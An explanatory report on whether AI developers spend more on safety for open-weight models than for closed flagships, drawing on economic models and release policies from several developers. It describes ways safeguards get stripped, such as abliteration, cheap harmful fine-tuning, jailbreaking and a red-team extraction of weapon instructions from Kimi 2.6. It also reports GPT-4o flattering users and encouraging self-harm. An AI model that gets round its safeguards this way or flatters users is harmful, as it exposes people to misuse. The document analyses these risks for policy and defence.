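# Safety spending on open-weight models compared with commercial flagships

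## What is being compared, and why budgets must be inferred

Companies that build large AI models usually either sell access to a model kept on their own computers or publish its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Several of the largest companies do both. Most also work to keep their models from helping with fraud, hacking or weapons, which takes money and time. The question is whether a company spends more on this work for the model it gives away than for the model it sells. It has reason to spend heavily on the open model because it cannot take published weights back, but it also has reason to spend little because it usually earns little from them.

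### Open-weight models, closed models and flagships

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained weights, then run and alter the model on their own hardware. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's app or its programming interface (API). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from systems that no outsider can use to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. The first four levels count as closed. At the fourth, customers can train the model further for their own purposes (fine-tune it), but only through the developer's service, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. At the fifth, they can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models "open source", though most of these releases leave out the training code and data, neither of which is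 needed to misuse a model.

A flagship is the strongest closed model a developer sells. It is usually more capable than an open-weight model: Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. A gap in safety work between an open-weight model and a flagship may therefore reflect a gap in ability. If different companies made them, it may also reflect differences in company size, country or culture. A within-developer comparison, between an open and a closed model from the same company, removes the company differences but leaves the ability gap. Such pairs exist, since CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all have open-weight models.

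The categories overlap when a developer publishes a model's weights and also sells access to a hosted copy, as the Chinese company Z.AI does with GLM-5.3. Z.AI's safeguards on the hosted copy protect only against misuse by its own customers.

### What "irreversible" means in practice

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetry a defining feature of the problem. Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, whose commercial interest in open release makes the statement somewhat more credible.

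A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual abusers. But anyone who already saved the file still has it and can upload it elsewhere.

Repairs do not reach those copies either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone switch to it.

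Some safeguards are separate from the model's weights. A hosted model usually runs with filters that check its inputs and outputs. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, and Casper and colleagues consider this valuable, but anyone running the model can turn them off.

Safety training is included when someone downloads a model because it changes the weights themselves, but it is fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid it, and other work in which harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakened it. Removing a model's tendency to refuse is called "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

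Two things soften the contrast. First, the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the direct danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, one such group can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Second, closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. Users get past them with carefully worded prompts (jailbreaking), and paid fine-tuning services have overridden them on hosted models, but the developer of a closed model can at least notice and respond.

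### Pre-release work and service-layer safeguards

Safety spending means the staff time, computing power, outside contracts and delay that a developer accepts to reduce harm from a model. Delay counts because a finished model earns nothing until it is released.

Some of this spending comes before launch. Pre-release work includes:

- **Data filtering**, which removes dangerous material before the model can learn it. Casper and colleagues describe one filter, aimed at knowledge useful for biological weapons, that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model itself. It also threw out many harmless documents.
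- **Safety training**, for example on thousands of sample conversations in which the right reply to a request for a nerve-agent recipe is a refusal.
- **Dangerous-capability tests**, which measure how much a model could help with an attack. The most demanding version is the worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model towards harmful ability to learn what a capable misuser could get from the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported, as Bengio and colleagues relate, that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.
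- **Red-teaming**, which means having people or programs try to make a model cause harm, to find the faults before others do. Mindgard, a security company, needed a week to get bomb-making instructions and chemical-weapon recipes out of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, CBS News reports. Mindgard did this after the release. A developer that pays for the same week beforehand is buying pre-release work.
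- **Outside review**, such as the tests that vetted security partners ran on GLM-5.3 before Z.AI published its weights.

Service-layer safeguards work only while the developer hosts the model. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer that doesn't publish weights can update filters, monitor use, cut off access or shut the system down. A filter might be a second, smaller model that reads each request and blocks the ones about culturing a pathogen. Through monitoring, Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The GPT-4o reversal is an example of an update.

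A company can keep spending on a closed model's safety for as long as it sells the model, and can direct that money at misuse it has seen. For an open-weight model, nearly all the useful safety spending has to happen before the weights are released.

### Three meanings of "more"

Someone who claims that open-weight models get more safety spending, or less, may mean the absolute amount, the share of what the model cost to develop or of what it earns, or the spending relative to the risk the model poses. People often use shares to discuss safety at the level of whole companies. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats a developer's computing power as a stock to divide among capability research, safety research and customers, and cites a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a minimum share for safety.

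These can give three different answers about the same pair of models. Take an invented company with one of each:

| | Flagship | Open-weight model | Which gets more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $40 million | $8 million | Flagship |
| Development cost | $1,000 million | $100 million | |
| Safety spending as a share of development cost | 4% | 8% | Open-weight model |
| Expected harm with no safety work | $200 million | $40 million | |
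| Safety spending per dollar of expected harm | 20 cents | 20 cents | Neither |

Revenue is a worse denominator than cost. If the flagship earns $2 billion and the open-weight model earns $10 million, safety spending is 2% of the flagship's revenue and 80% of the open-weight model's, but the 80% mostly reflects how little the company charges. The first row can also mislead. If $34 million of the flagship's $40 million pays for filters, monitoring and the staff who handle bans, only $6 million goes to pre-release work, which is less than the open-weight model's $8 million.

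Safety's share of spending is also likely to be higher for smaller models, whatever a company's priorities, because some tests have a fixed price. A week of red-teaming costs about the same on a model that took $100 million to develop as on one that took $1 billion, so a high percentage on a cheap model may reflect only those fixed prices. Spending relative to risk is the closest of the three measures to showing whether a company spent enough on a model's safety, but it is the hardest to calculate because it needs a figure for the risk.

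### Marginal risk

People usually think about that figure in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If an attacker can already get the same help from a free model, another model of equal ability adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies now use marginal risk to state how much risk they are willing to accept.

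How much an open-weight release adds to available capabilities depends heavily on the baseline. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's pre-release study, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. The release looks like a small addition compared with those rival open models, but a large one compared with a world in which ability at that level came only with a developer's filters and account checks. Even with the rival models available, the study concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

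Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for open-weight models well below the closed frontier. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because someone who wants to misuse it can train it further. These positions are consistent only if the comparison is between what someone could extract from the open weights and what they could get from the closed model after bypassing its safeguards. Comparing ordinary benchmark scores would understate the marginal risk.

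Bengio and colleagues also point out that small increases in risk add up. If each of ten releases raises total risk by 5% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully call its own increase small, but total risk ends up about 63% higher than it was before the first release.

### No published budgets

No developer is known to have published a safety budget for a single model, open or closed. Published figures cover whole companies. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Epoch AI, a research institute, has broken down company spending by category, using press reports for Anthropic and listing documents for the Chinese developers MiniMax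 and Z.ai. It estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. Either sum could include safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites one developer whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that share includes both capability and safety research.

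Staff numbers have the same limit. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, but that figure isn't broken down by model. Model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model and its tests, cover one model at a time. But Casper and colleagues complain that the cards often omit how much data a developer filtered out and how much computing power the filtering took, so an outsider cannot work out what even the filtering cost.

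Secrecy is probably only part of the reason safety budgets must be inferred. A company that builds a filter for one model will use it on the next, and the team that monitors for misuse covers every hosted model at once. Someone inside the company would have to decide how to split those costs between models, and two reasonable accountants could reach very different figures.

That leaves four kinds of indirect evidence. Developers' statements about their priorities and release rules are the easiest to collect, but promises are easy to make. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

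The cost of a delay is difficult to estimate from outside, although delays look like harder evidence because a company that holds back a product gives up sales. The cost may even be negative. Anthropic's shares rose when it postponed its next model on safety grounds in November 2026, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

Disclosed safety work, meaning the tests, filters and reviews that a developer describes in public, is the closest thing to an itemised account of safety spending, but it also depends on publishing habits. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to measure safety's share of three companies' published research by using a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The post warns readers to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two,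 because DeepMind's sample came from a list of papers and the others came from blogs. Model cards have the same problem, since a longer one may record more work or just more writing.

Independent tests don't rely on the developer's word, but they measure results, which depend on more than spending. A cheaper method may work better than an expensive one. Testing a closed model through its API also tests the filters around it, while testing downloaded weights tests only the model. A flagship can therefore score better on refusing harmful requests even if its developer spent less on safety before launch.

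## Two economic arguments and a simple model of the safety budget

Without published safety budgets, we can instead ask how much a company would spend on safety if it considered only its own costs and gains. The answer depends on whether the fact that an open-weight release cannot be undone matters more than the fact that it brings in little money.

### The argument for spending more

The case for a larger budget on the open model has four steps:

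1. A developer cannot recall or repair weights once it has published them.
2. It must therefore find any serious fault before release.
3. If a fault does harm later, people will blame the developer.
4. Pre-release work is therefore worth more on an open-weight model than on a closed one, which the developer can still monitor and patch.

Few dispute that published copies of a model's weights are permanent, but the extra harm they allow may fade. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how soon different groups would get a comparable model by other routes, such as theft or a rival's release, if a developer withheld its weights. At the paper's illustrative rates, a well-resourced attacker would need about a year on average. The paper's formula then implies that such an attacker keeps 39% of the initial advantage from a release after one year and 15% after two. Casual misusers, who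 lack those other routes, keep nearly all of it. The permanence of a release therefore matters most for harms that people without money or skill could not otherwise cause.

Testing before release also finds only some of the faults. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, warns of a "capability overhang", in which improvements made after release can take a model well beyond what its first safety evaluations showed. Casper and colleagues list such improvements, including fine-tuning on a handful of examples and letting a model reason in repeated steps. A worst-case fine-tuning test catches some of this in advance, but no developer can test for a technique that has not been invented. Where tests cannot find a danger, the fact that a release cannot be undone is a reason to hold the model back rather than spend more on testing.

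Blame is the weakest step. When an unmodified model misbehaves, its maker is named, as Moonshot was when CBS News reported on Kimi 2.6. But much of the serious misuse would come through altered copies. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several countries, which makes it hard to settle who is accountable for a harm. Watermarks meant to trace a model's output can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or merging. Some of the blame may also fall on open-weight models in general, through a public backlash or new restrictions. All open developers would share those consequences, so each has less reason to spend money on preventing them.

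### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out an economic theory of irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Arrow and Fisher were thinking about wilderness, and they concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the irreversible activity to some degree.

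Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. A landowner can preserve or develop a tract of land now, and faces the same choice again later. Developing now rules out preservation for good, while preserving now leaves both choices open. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in either state, but the landowner will find out before the later choice. The gain from being able to choose after finding out is the option value:

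option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the landowner's expected value from finding out and then picking the better use, and the second is their expected value from picking a use on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because after finding out, the landowner can still make the choice they would have made without finding out.

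Publishing weights is like developing the land. Suppose, with invented figures, that a finished model is worth $230 million to its developer if released today and $200 million if released next quarter, before counting any losses from a fault. The model has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and the developer will know by next quarter whether it has one. If the weights are open, a fault costs the developer $500 million. Releasing today is worth 230 − 0.2 × 500 = $130 million. Waiting, and then releasing only a sound model, is worth 0.8 × 200 = $160 million. So the developer should wait, even though waiting lowers the model's value by $30 million. Deciding next quarter without knowing whether the model has a fault would be worth 200 − 0.2 × 500 = $100 million, so the option value is 160 − 100 = $60 million.

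Suppose the model is closed and the developer can contain a fault after launch, limiting the loss to $100 million. Waiting saves at most 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million but still costs $30 million, so the developer should launch today.

Delaying the release of an open-weight model that earns little sacrifices little revenue. The case for delay is stronger if a missed quarter costs $3 million than if it costs $30 million. Low revenue is usually an argument for spending less on safety, but it also makes delay a cheap form of safety spending.

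The argument for delay holds only if the developer learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In the example, a developer that spends the quarter idle ends up with $100 million and would have done better to release at once. A delay is therefore evidence of safety spending only if tests or outside review took place during it.

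One way to learn is to sell access first and publish the weights later. Commey notes that Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Whether or not it was the purpose, the eleven-day gap gave Moonshot a chance to watch real use while it could still change its mind. Releasing in stages makes the choice less stark than the one between preserving and developing a forest. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that some of the theory's conclusions need modifying when development comes in degrees. *Real Option AI* (2025) applies similar mathematics to AI products and explains why companies commonly make cheap, reversible patches in bursts but rarely make costlier, less reversible changes. A weight release is an extreme example of a less reversible change.

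Waiting can also close off options. According to the OECD chapter, climate policy faces irreversibility on both sides, because money spent on control cannot be recovered and neither can the climate that inaction damages. An AI developer that waits may likewise find that programmers have settled on a rival's model. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter cites, option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than what the forest was worth and to whom. Evidence from elsewhere is thin and mixed. If AI is like the forests, irreversibility matters less than the size of the loss and the share the developer bears.

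### The argument for spending less

The opposing case is also short:

1. An open-weight model earns its developer little directly.
2. It has no paying customers who would leave after a failure.
3. Most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the company.
4. The developer therefore gains little by preventing that harm.

Open-weight models usually earn little revenue, but not always. Commey reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI accelerator chips. Few users own that much hardware, so most must rent access, which Moonshot sells. But any other company with the hardware can host the same weights, which limits what Moonshot can charge.

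The lack of paying customers matters because fees can give a provider a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a hosted model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the reputational damage or penalties, and the provider does not. Tsoy shows that the provider invests in safety anyway, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and they will pay a higher fee for it. The provider captures only part of that added value, so it may still invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

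Tsoy leaves open-weight providers to later work, but the formula allows a guess. A provider's extra safety investment depends on its bargaining power over fees, and a developer that gives its model away has none, so its extra investment would be zero. The travel agencies would then do more safety training on their own copies, which could make up much of the difference for mistakes that cost them money. Nobody would make it up for deliberate misuse, since a fraudster running the weights has no reason to train them to refuse. Tsoy's model also covers only everyday errors, not the catastrophic risks for which the case for heavy pre-release work on open weights is strongest.

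The strongest part of the argument concerns harm to outsiders. In Commey's model, a laboratory maximises its profit minus some fraction, possibly small, of the harm it causes. Commey argues that a company can release models too freely when a release wins it users or hurts a competitor but the harm from misuse falls on people it does not insure, and that weak liability lets the company leave that harm out of its calculation. The same reasoning applies to closed models, but the people harmed by their failures are sometimes customers, who can cancel.

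### Indirect gains from open models

Companies can benefit commercially from releasing open-weight models. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* notes that their frameworks often become industry standards, as was happening with Meta's Llama, and that the open-source community is a good place to recruit. Commey adds that an open release can turn a competitor's product into a cheap commodity and encourage outsiders to build products that work with the model. Cloud companies can profit from selling computing power whether customers use open or closed models. Meta has said publicly that it benefits from wide adoption of Llama.

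These gains weaken the claim that an open-weight model is worth little to its developer, but they raise the safety budget only if a failure would take them away. A scandal over a model could damage the company's reputation and put off engineers it hoped to hire. A failure would not undo the damage to a competitor, since a rival that cut its prices to compete with a free model cannot raise them again because someone used that model for fraud. A position as the industry standard is only partly at risk, because businesses that have built on a model would find it expensive to leave even after a bad failure.

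So two companies with equally valuable open models could have quite different reasons to make them safe. A company that releases a model mainly to look responsible and attract researchers has more to lose from a failure than one that releases a model mainly to undercut a rival, even if the second company gains more from the release.

### A formal model of how open to be

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) model the revenue side of this as a game in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. A developer builds a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). A second company then adapts the model to a specialized use. If the model is nearly closed, the developer takes a share of the revenue and pays to host it. If it is fully open, the developer gets only a reputational benefit, defined as a fraction of the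 adapted model's performance. The developer also pays to document and release the model, a cost that includes "safety risk management" and rises with both openness and performance.

Qiu and colleagues find that, with a starting performance of 1 and a reputational benefit of 0.1 per unit of performance, the developer keeps the model almost entirely closed and gets a payoff of 0.49. By the same formulas, full openness would give it a payoff of about −0.85. The second company would improve the model to a performance of about 1.5, which would earn the developer about 0.15 in reputation against a release cost of 1.

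In general, the stronger the starting model, the more closed the developer prefers to keep it. Weaker models are worth partly opening because outsiders can improve them and the developer gives up little revenue. Qiu and colleagues compare this with company practice, citing Google's release of less capable open models alongside stronger closed ones.

They then add a regulator that penalises models falling short of a set degree of openness. If the model is weak, a moderate penalty can leave both the developer and the company that adapts the model better off. If the model is strong, the penalty can at most shift gains from the developer to the adapting company. If the required openness is too high for the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If the required openness and the penalty are both too high, the developer may not release the model at all.

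This supports the view that developers mostly release the weights of models they expect to earn little from. It is not evidence that they spend more on making open models safe, because the authors assume that result. A formula fixes the release cost, so the developer cannot choose to do less safety work, and a closed model carries almost none of that cost. The game also leaves out harm from misuse, which the authors acknowledge a regulator would have to consider.

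### A formula for the safety budget

A simpler model lets the developer choose how much safety work to do. Suppose it spends an amount s on pre-release work and wants the smallest total of:

s + p·L·exp(−s/k)

Here p is the chance of a serious failure if the developer does nothing, and L is the loss the developer itself would bear from one. The parameter k measures how hard the risk is to reduce, so each dollar achieves less when k is larger. Because of the exponential term, equal amounts of spending cut the risk by equal proportions. If k is $10 million, each additional $7 million or so halves the remaining risk.

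The developer should keep spending as long as another dollar cuts its expected loss by more than a dollar. At spending s, another dollar cuts the expected loss by (pL/k)·exp(−s/k) dollars. Setting that equal to one gives the best budget:

s = k·ln(pL/k)

If pL is smaller than k, the logarithm is negative and the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar would save less than a dollar.

The figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars. In every row, the probability of serious failure without safety work, p, is 0.2.

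| Case | L | k | Best budget s | Chance of failure left | Budget plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, developer bears the full loss | 500 | 10 | 23 | 2% | 33 |
| Closed, monitoring and patches limit the loss | 100 | 10 | 7 | 10% | 17 |
| Closed, with a further 900 of revenue at stake | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 1% | 40 |
| Open, developer bears only a tenth of the loss | 50 | 10 | 0 | 20% | 10 |
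| Open, safeguards fairly easy to strip out | 500 | 30 | 36 | 6% | 66 |
| Open, safeguards very easy to strip out | 500 | 100 | 0 | 20% | 100 |

The first two rows illustrate the argument from finality. A developer spends $7 million before launch on a closed model that it can patch later, and $23 million on an open-weight model that it cannot. In the third row, the closed model also has customers' revenue at stake, so it gets the larger budget, $30 million. With these figures, the two models get equal budgets when the closed one has $400 million of revenue at stake, because the total loss is then $500 million for each.

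The fourth row models the argument from missing revenue. The failure still does $500 million of damage, but other people bear $450 million of it, so the developer spends nothing. If it bore the whole loss, it would spend $23 million and cut the expected damage from $100 million to $10 million. With these values, a developer does no safety work unless it expects to bear more than a tenth of the damage. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so even full legal liability for a very large catastrophe would leave much of the damage out of L.

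The exponential curve is only a convenient choice, and the pattern holds without it. Tsoy uses a curve in which the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training, a form that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for spending on computer security. If the simplest curve of that type, 1/(1 + s/k), replaces exp(−s/k), the best budgets become 22, 4, 35, 0, 25 and 0, in the order of the table.

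The formula covers only work before launch, so it excludes the cost of running filters and monitoring on a closed model. It also uses the same p for both models, though a more capable flagship may start with a greater chance of serious failure and so need a larger budget.

### When others can strip the safeguards out

The last two rows of the table keep the loss at $500 million and change only k. When k rises from 10 to 30, the budget rises from $23 million to $36 million because the developer has to buy more safety work to get useful protection. The budget peaks at about $37 million, when k is about 37. It then falls to zero at k = 100, where a dollar of safeguards saves no more than a dollar.

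A bigger safety budget therefore does not always mean a safer model. At k = 30 the developer spends over 50% more than at k = 10, yet the chance of failure is three times as high.

Current methods for making the safeguards on open-weight models hard to remove probably belong towards the high end. Casper and colleagues report that in outside tests, even the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, though their developers often claim thousands or tens of thousands. They add that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Data filtering looks more promising, though one implementation had little effect on gpt-oss.

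Not every misuser will retrain a model, however. Commey treats safeguards as useful against casual misuse even if experts can remove them. Suppose half of the $500 million loss would come from casual users, whom ordinary refusal training deters (k = 10), and half from people willing to retrain the model (k = 100). If the developer can budget for each group separately, it should spend 10 × ln(50/10) = $16 million on the casual users and nothing on the others. A company may therefore be following its incentives when it spends a reasonable sum on teaching a model to refuse and nothing on making the refusals hard to remove.

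Casper and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that incentives for private companies to develop robust safeguards for the most advanced open-weight models "are currently limited". They add that the work may be a risky investment with limited reward for researchers, since any safeguard will resist only some amount of tampering. This is the judgement of more than twenty researchers from universities, government institutes and companies, but it comes in their closing discussion and is not based on spending data. Under the formula, incentives could be limited because the developer bears too little of the loss, which liability would help address, or because safeguards work too poorly to be worth buying, which research would help address. Competitors can also use a published safeguard for free, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research.

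Their claim is about safeguards, and a developer that gives up on those may still spend heavily on testing. At k = 100, safeguards are not worth buying, and releasing the model carries an expected loss of $100 million. If the release is worth $200 million to the developer, it should go ahead and expect a net $100 million. A test that reliably identified a dangerous model would let the developer withhold it in the one case in five where it was dangerous, for an expected 0.8 × 200 = $160 million before paying for the test. The test is therefore worth up to $60 million, the option value from the earlier example. A test that caught only half the dangerous models would be worth up to $30 million. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss was spending of this kind, because it informed the release decision without making the weights safer.

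The test has that value only if a bad result would stop the release. A developer that bears $50 million of the damage would release a dangerous model anyway, because the release brings in $200 million. The test is therefore worth nothing to that developer, though it might still run one for appearances or because a law required it.

Weak safeguards also make withholding more likely. The last column of the table gives the developer's total cost of a release, which is $33 million when safeguards work well, $66 million when k is 30 and $100 million when k is 100. A developer that expects to gain $50 million from an open release should go ahead in the first case and hold the model back in the other two. If it cancelled a model for safety reasons, its accounts might show very little safety spending on that model unless they included the gains it gave up.

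### What each argument predicts

Developers' statements, release delays, disclosed safety work and independent test results should differ depending on which of the two pressures affects safety spending more. The pattern should differ again if the finality of releasing weights has the stronger effect but safeguards are easy to remove.

| Evidence | Finality wins | Missing revenue wins | Finality wins, but safeguards are easy to strip |
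|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Stricter release rules for open weights than for hosted models | Rules written around hosted products; open releases get little separate treatment | Rules about when to withhold weights |
| Delays | Open models wait while tests run, and some change as a result | Open models ship on schedule; safety delays affect flagships | Open models wait for test results, and some never appear |
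| Disclosed work | More pre-release work than on the same company's flagship | Fewer tests and thinner documents than for the flagship | Much testing, little work on hardening the weights |
| Independent tests | The open model refuses harmful requests as well as the flagship does without its filters | The open model refuses less often | Refusals hold for ordinary users and fail after fine-tuning |

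A company under either pressure would want to sound careful, so its statements distinguish the two pressures only when they include a rule that commits it to something expensive, such as withholding a finished model.

Both arguments allow for delays to open-weight models, since a release that cannot be undone is worth delaying and low revenue makes the delay cheap. A month's delay to a flagship may cost its developer far more than a month's delay to an open model, so equal delays do not mean equal spending. What the developer did during the delay, and whether it was prepared to cancel the release, are more informative than the length of the delay.

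The type of safety work a company discloses matters as well as the amount. Worst-case fine-tuning tests have little purpose for a closed model whose customers cannot retrain it, so a company that runs them on its open models is responding to their openness. Refusal training is much weaker evidence of this, because companies do it on both kinds of model.

Independent tests distinguish between the two arguments best when they compare the open model with the flagship with its filters removed, but outsiders can rarely arrange this. Tests of resistance to fine-tuning are less informative about spending because, if k is high, a model whose developer spent $36 million on safeguards and one whose developer spent nothing may both fail within an afternoon.

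## Developers' release rules and public statements

Some developers have adopted standing rules for publishing weights, while others have only explained their choices. How much a rule constrains a company depends on how often it would block something the company wanted to do, and on who decides whether the company has complied.

### What the November 2026 framework asks for

Some of the most detailed advice on what to do before publishing weights is in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI released in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues advise developers to start before training by choosing training data with misuse in mind and estimating the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, so a company training a bigger open model should also plan for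 more safety work.

Once the model exists, the developer should run worst-case fine-tuning tests and try other kinds of tampering, such as editing the weights or merging the model with others. Tampering gives a better estimate of the most someone could get out of a model than ordinary testing with prompts, which shows only a minimum. Auditors need access to the weights for this work. The developer should also repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the training data, the tools the model can use or its release plan, so testing is a recurring cost.

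The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish the weights of a green model, whose risk would remain acceptable even if someone removed its safeguards. For a yellow model, the developer restricts access, for example to vetted researchers, or offers a hosted version while it keeps evaluating the weights. It suspends the release of a red model.

Openness makes the most difference in the yellow zone. A company can manage moderate risk in a closed model with service-layer safeguards, so it may be able to sell access to a model that is not ready for open release. This rule applies the argument from finality, and a developer that followed it would do more pre-release work on an open model than on an equally capable closed one.

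However, the framework is advice and sets no minimum budget or testing period. Z.AI helped write it three months after releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, so it partly describes what Z.AI was already doing.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek adopted rules of its own a month later. It had published nearly all of its large models until then, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, and DeepSeek described itself in an earlier document as "adhering to an open-source approach". In December 2026 it posted a summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from very capable models. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported three levels:

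| Level | Ability of the model | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish the weights and offer the model as a service |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek must compare the risks with its red lines, apply strict safeguards, obtain explicit approval, test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release |
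| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek must show, and record internally, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines; otherwise it may not publish the weights |

DeepSeek's red lines are the limits beyond which it considers a risk unacceptable. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that DeepSeek will compare models separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore face the strictest conditions if it is very good at hacking. Tse and colleagues do not examine loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

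Two parts of DeepSeek's policy address the difference between open and closed models. DeepSeek plans to test models it may publish with the service-layer safeguards switched off. It will also approve hosted access and weight release separately, so it could sell access to a model while keeping its weights private. DeepSeek says the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it. Tse and colleagues made the same point in similar words a month earlier, so DeepSeek may have drawn on their framework.

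The policy commits DeepSeek to spending money, since testing without guardrails takes staff time and computing power. A model whose weights DeepSeek cannot publish also loses one of its main attractions. According to the business site Inc. Russia, an internal ethics committee must approve releases at the middle level. If DeepSeek cannot show the required margin at the top level, it may postpone the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, any of which would count as safety spending.

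But DeepSeek judges its own compliance and keeps its record of the safety margin internal. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that the company acknowledges its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The article also cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, which found published safety-test results for only 3.6% of them. The companies may have run tests they did not publish. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in 2025, citing one unnamed source, that DeepSeek had run evaluations it never announced.

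The levels also depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 60 on a test of hacking skill, when the best open-weight model scores 55 and the best closed model 80. DeepSeek must test it without guardrails and get it approved. If Moonshot publishes a model the following week that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to the lowest level and no longer needs those steps.

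This follows from the idea of marginal risk, but it gives each developer a reason to let a rival go first and pay for the more expensive tests. Withholding weights may also only delay their release. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones as closely as they do now, a frontier model that DeepSeek withholds today could fall to the lowest level within a year or so.

### Thinking Machines' two questions

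A developer could close that loophole by asking whether a model makes harm easier, as well as whether it is the most capable available. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI developer, did this when it assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company acknowledges that a weight release is irreversible and says it looked for added risk beyond existing open-weight models. It did not consider a model safe merely because others were more capable, and it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use.

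The company's general rule consists of two questions. To answer "Is the model safe?", it tests which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens when someone removes the guardrails. To answer "Is the ecosystem ready?", it looks at conditions outside the model, including whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable next year if defences improve.

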